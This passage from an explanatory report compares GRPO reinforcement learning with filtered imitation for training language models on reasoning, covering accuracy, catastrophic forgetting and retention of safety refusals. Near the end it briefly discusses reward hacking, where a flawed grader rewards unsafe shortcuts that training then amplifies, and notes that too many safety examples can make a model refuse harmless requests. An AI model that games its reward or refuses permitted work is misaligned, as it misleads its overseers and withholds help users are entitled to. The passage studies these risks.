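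Chaudhry found that GRPO improved accuracy much more than filtered imitation did on counting problems with whole-number answers. Starting from 67.3%, GRPO reached 78.8% and one round of filtered imitation reached 69.6%, with the same number of samples for each method and problems of mixed difficulty. Tuning does not explain the gap, because Chaudhry searched for the best imitation settings in 27 trial runs but used a single existing recipe for GRPO.

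Most of GRPO's gain on these problems came from the hard ones. The original model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the imitation models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 training prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 kept samples. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of samples per problem might narrow the gap.

Filtered imitation came much closer to GRPO in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems. The best version, RAFT++, trained only on correct responses and nearly matched GRPO. It improved faster than GRPO in the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its responses quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

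| Study and model size | Before training | One round of filtered imitation | Filtered imitation with resampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, 4 billion, selected problems | 67.3% | 66.9% | 70.1%, three rounds | 77.8% |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7 billion | 23.6% | Not tested | 56.1%, every iteration | 56.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues, 3 billion | 13.1% | Not tested | 27.6%, every iteration | 28.4% |

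RAFT++'s results suggest that discarding failed samples reduces performance only slightly. They do not measure the effect of training on a fixed dataset, because RAFT++ draws new samples at every iteration. In Chaudhry's experiment, three rounds of resampling recovered about 30% of the gap. That gain of 3.2 points is only slightly larger than the changes of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry saw when testing the same model on a different machine.

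GRPO mainly made the model more reliable. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 98 of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96. A developer with a trustworthy answer checker could get some of the same benefit by drawing more samples from the original model.

Some developers combine offline and online training. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for physical agents, calls reinforcement learning an expensive way to scale reasoning. The model's developers used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to write solutions, kept about a million after filtering, and trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them before a second stage of reinforcement learning. Reviewers could read the solutions before the fresh copy learned from them, but the policy that wrote them had already been trained online.

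### Which method forgets less?

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* compared GRPO with imitation of external answers by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. It tried dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on six older benchmarks. GRPO improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones, even without a KL penalty. Imitation reached similar performance on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting.

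The proposed explanation is that many policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the initial policy. Suppose a model should answer with any even digit, and initially answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcing its own correct answers leads it to answer "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25% of the time, with a KL divergence from the initial policy of log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. Imitating a teacher that always answers "8" also makes the model always correct, but the divergence is log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats.

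The KL divergence between the original and trained models accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language models. On the small task, training the model to imitate the correct answers closest to its original behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the training data mattered more than the algorithm.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that one round of filtered imitation caused far more forgetting than GRPO. By the reasoning above, it should have caused little, since filtering the starting policy's samples produces exactly the 75–25 split. They drew five responses per prompt from the starting policy, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. After training on general-knowledge questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on other tasks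 fell by 14.0 points, compared with 0.5 under GRPO. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the falls were 34.6 and 0.3 points. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also limited what the models learned.

Exact imitation would have kept the model close to the starting policy, so the forgetting probably comes from other changes a network makes while fitting a limited set of samples. The 1/q cap does not cover these changes.

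Resampling at the start of every epoch removed most of the forgetting and still gave target accuracy at least as high as imitating a larger model did. Imitating samples saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself, so a fixed dataset can preserve old abilities, although creating this one requires an online run.

Distance from the starting model only partly explains forgetting. Across the small models for which Chen and colleagues report this distance, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. The Qwen model moved three times as far when trained to imitate a larger model's answers to the general-knowledge questions as when trained to imitate its own, but it forgot slightly less.

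### Does earlier safety training survive?

If models forget how to refuse harmful requests the way they forget other abilities, online training should preserve refusals better than a single round of filtered imitation. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among the five tasks they used to measure forgetting, but they report only the average change. An average fall of 1 point could mean that both safety tests fell by 2.5 points and the other three tasks didn't change. The old benchmarks in *RL's Razor* include one on truthfulness but none on refusals.

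Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested safety directly with about 1,400 harmful or provocative prompts. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3 points after reinforcement learning with automatic answer checking and rose by 25 points after imitation. But the comparison was not well matched, because the two imitation models had 32 billion parameters and five of the six reinforcement learning models had 7 billion. The imitation models were also published models trained on demonstrations instead of their own filtered samples.

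The average also hides some increases in harmful responses. Two of the reinforcement learning models started from a mathematics model that had little safety behaviour to lose, since it gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the prompts in the largest test set. The other three started from instruction-tuned models, and their rates on that set rose, from 14.3% to 14.9% and 17.1% in the two smaller models and from 9.9% to 15.7% in the largest. The rate rose much more in the two imitation models trained from the same 32-billion-parameter starting model as the largest, reaching 27.5% and 50.3%.

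Developers can also protect safety behaviour while still training offline. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes adding safety examples to the training set as promising, though too many can make a model refuse harmless requests. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that using imitation to add safety behaviour to a reasoning model often weakens its reasoning, and that reinforcement learning gives a better balance between safety and reasoning.

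A flawed reward could change these results. Cho and colleagues prove that ideal training leaves average safety unchanged if a response's chance of earning the reward is independent of whether it is safe. A grader that accepts unsafe shortcuts breaks this condition. The pass/fail example in the fourth section showed that staying near the starting policy does not remove the shortcuts. None of these studies measured both forgetting and reward hacking under a grader with known flaws.

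With a reliable grader, online training usually taught the new task better and preserved more of the old behaviour. Offline training, with one round on a fixed dataset, is easier to check, but in these experiments it was several points less accurate and could erase earlier abilities. Resampling once per epoch prevented most of the forgetting, but it produces more datasets to check and gives exploits more chances to compound.
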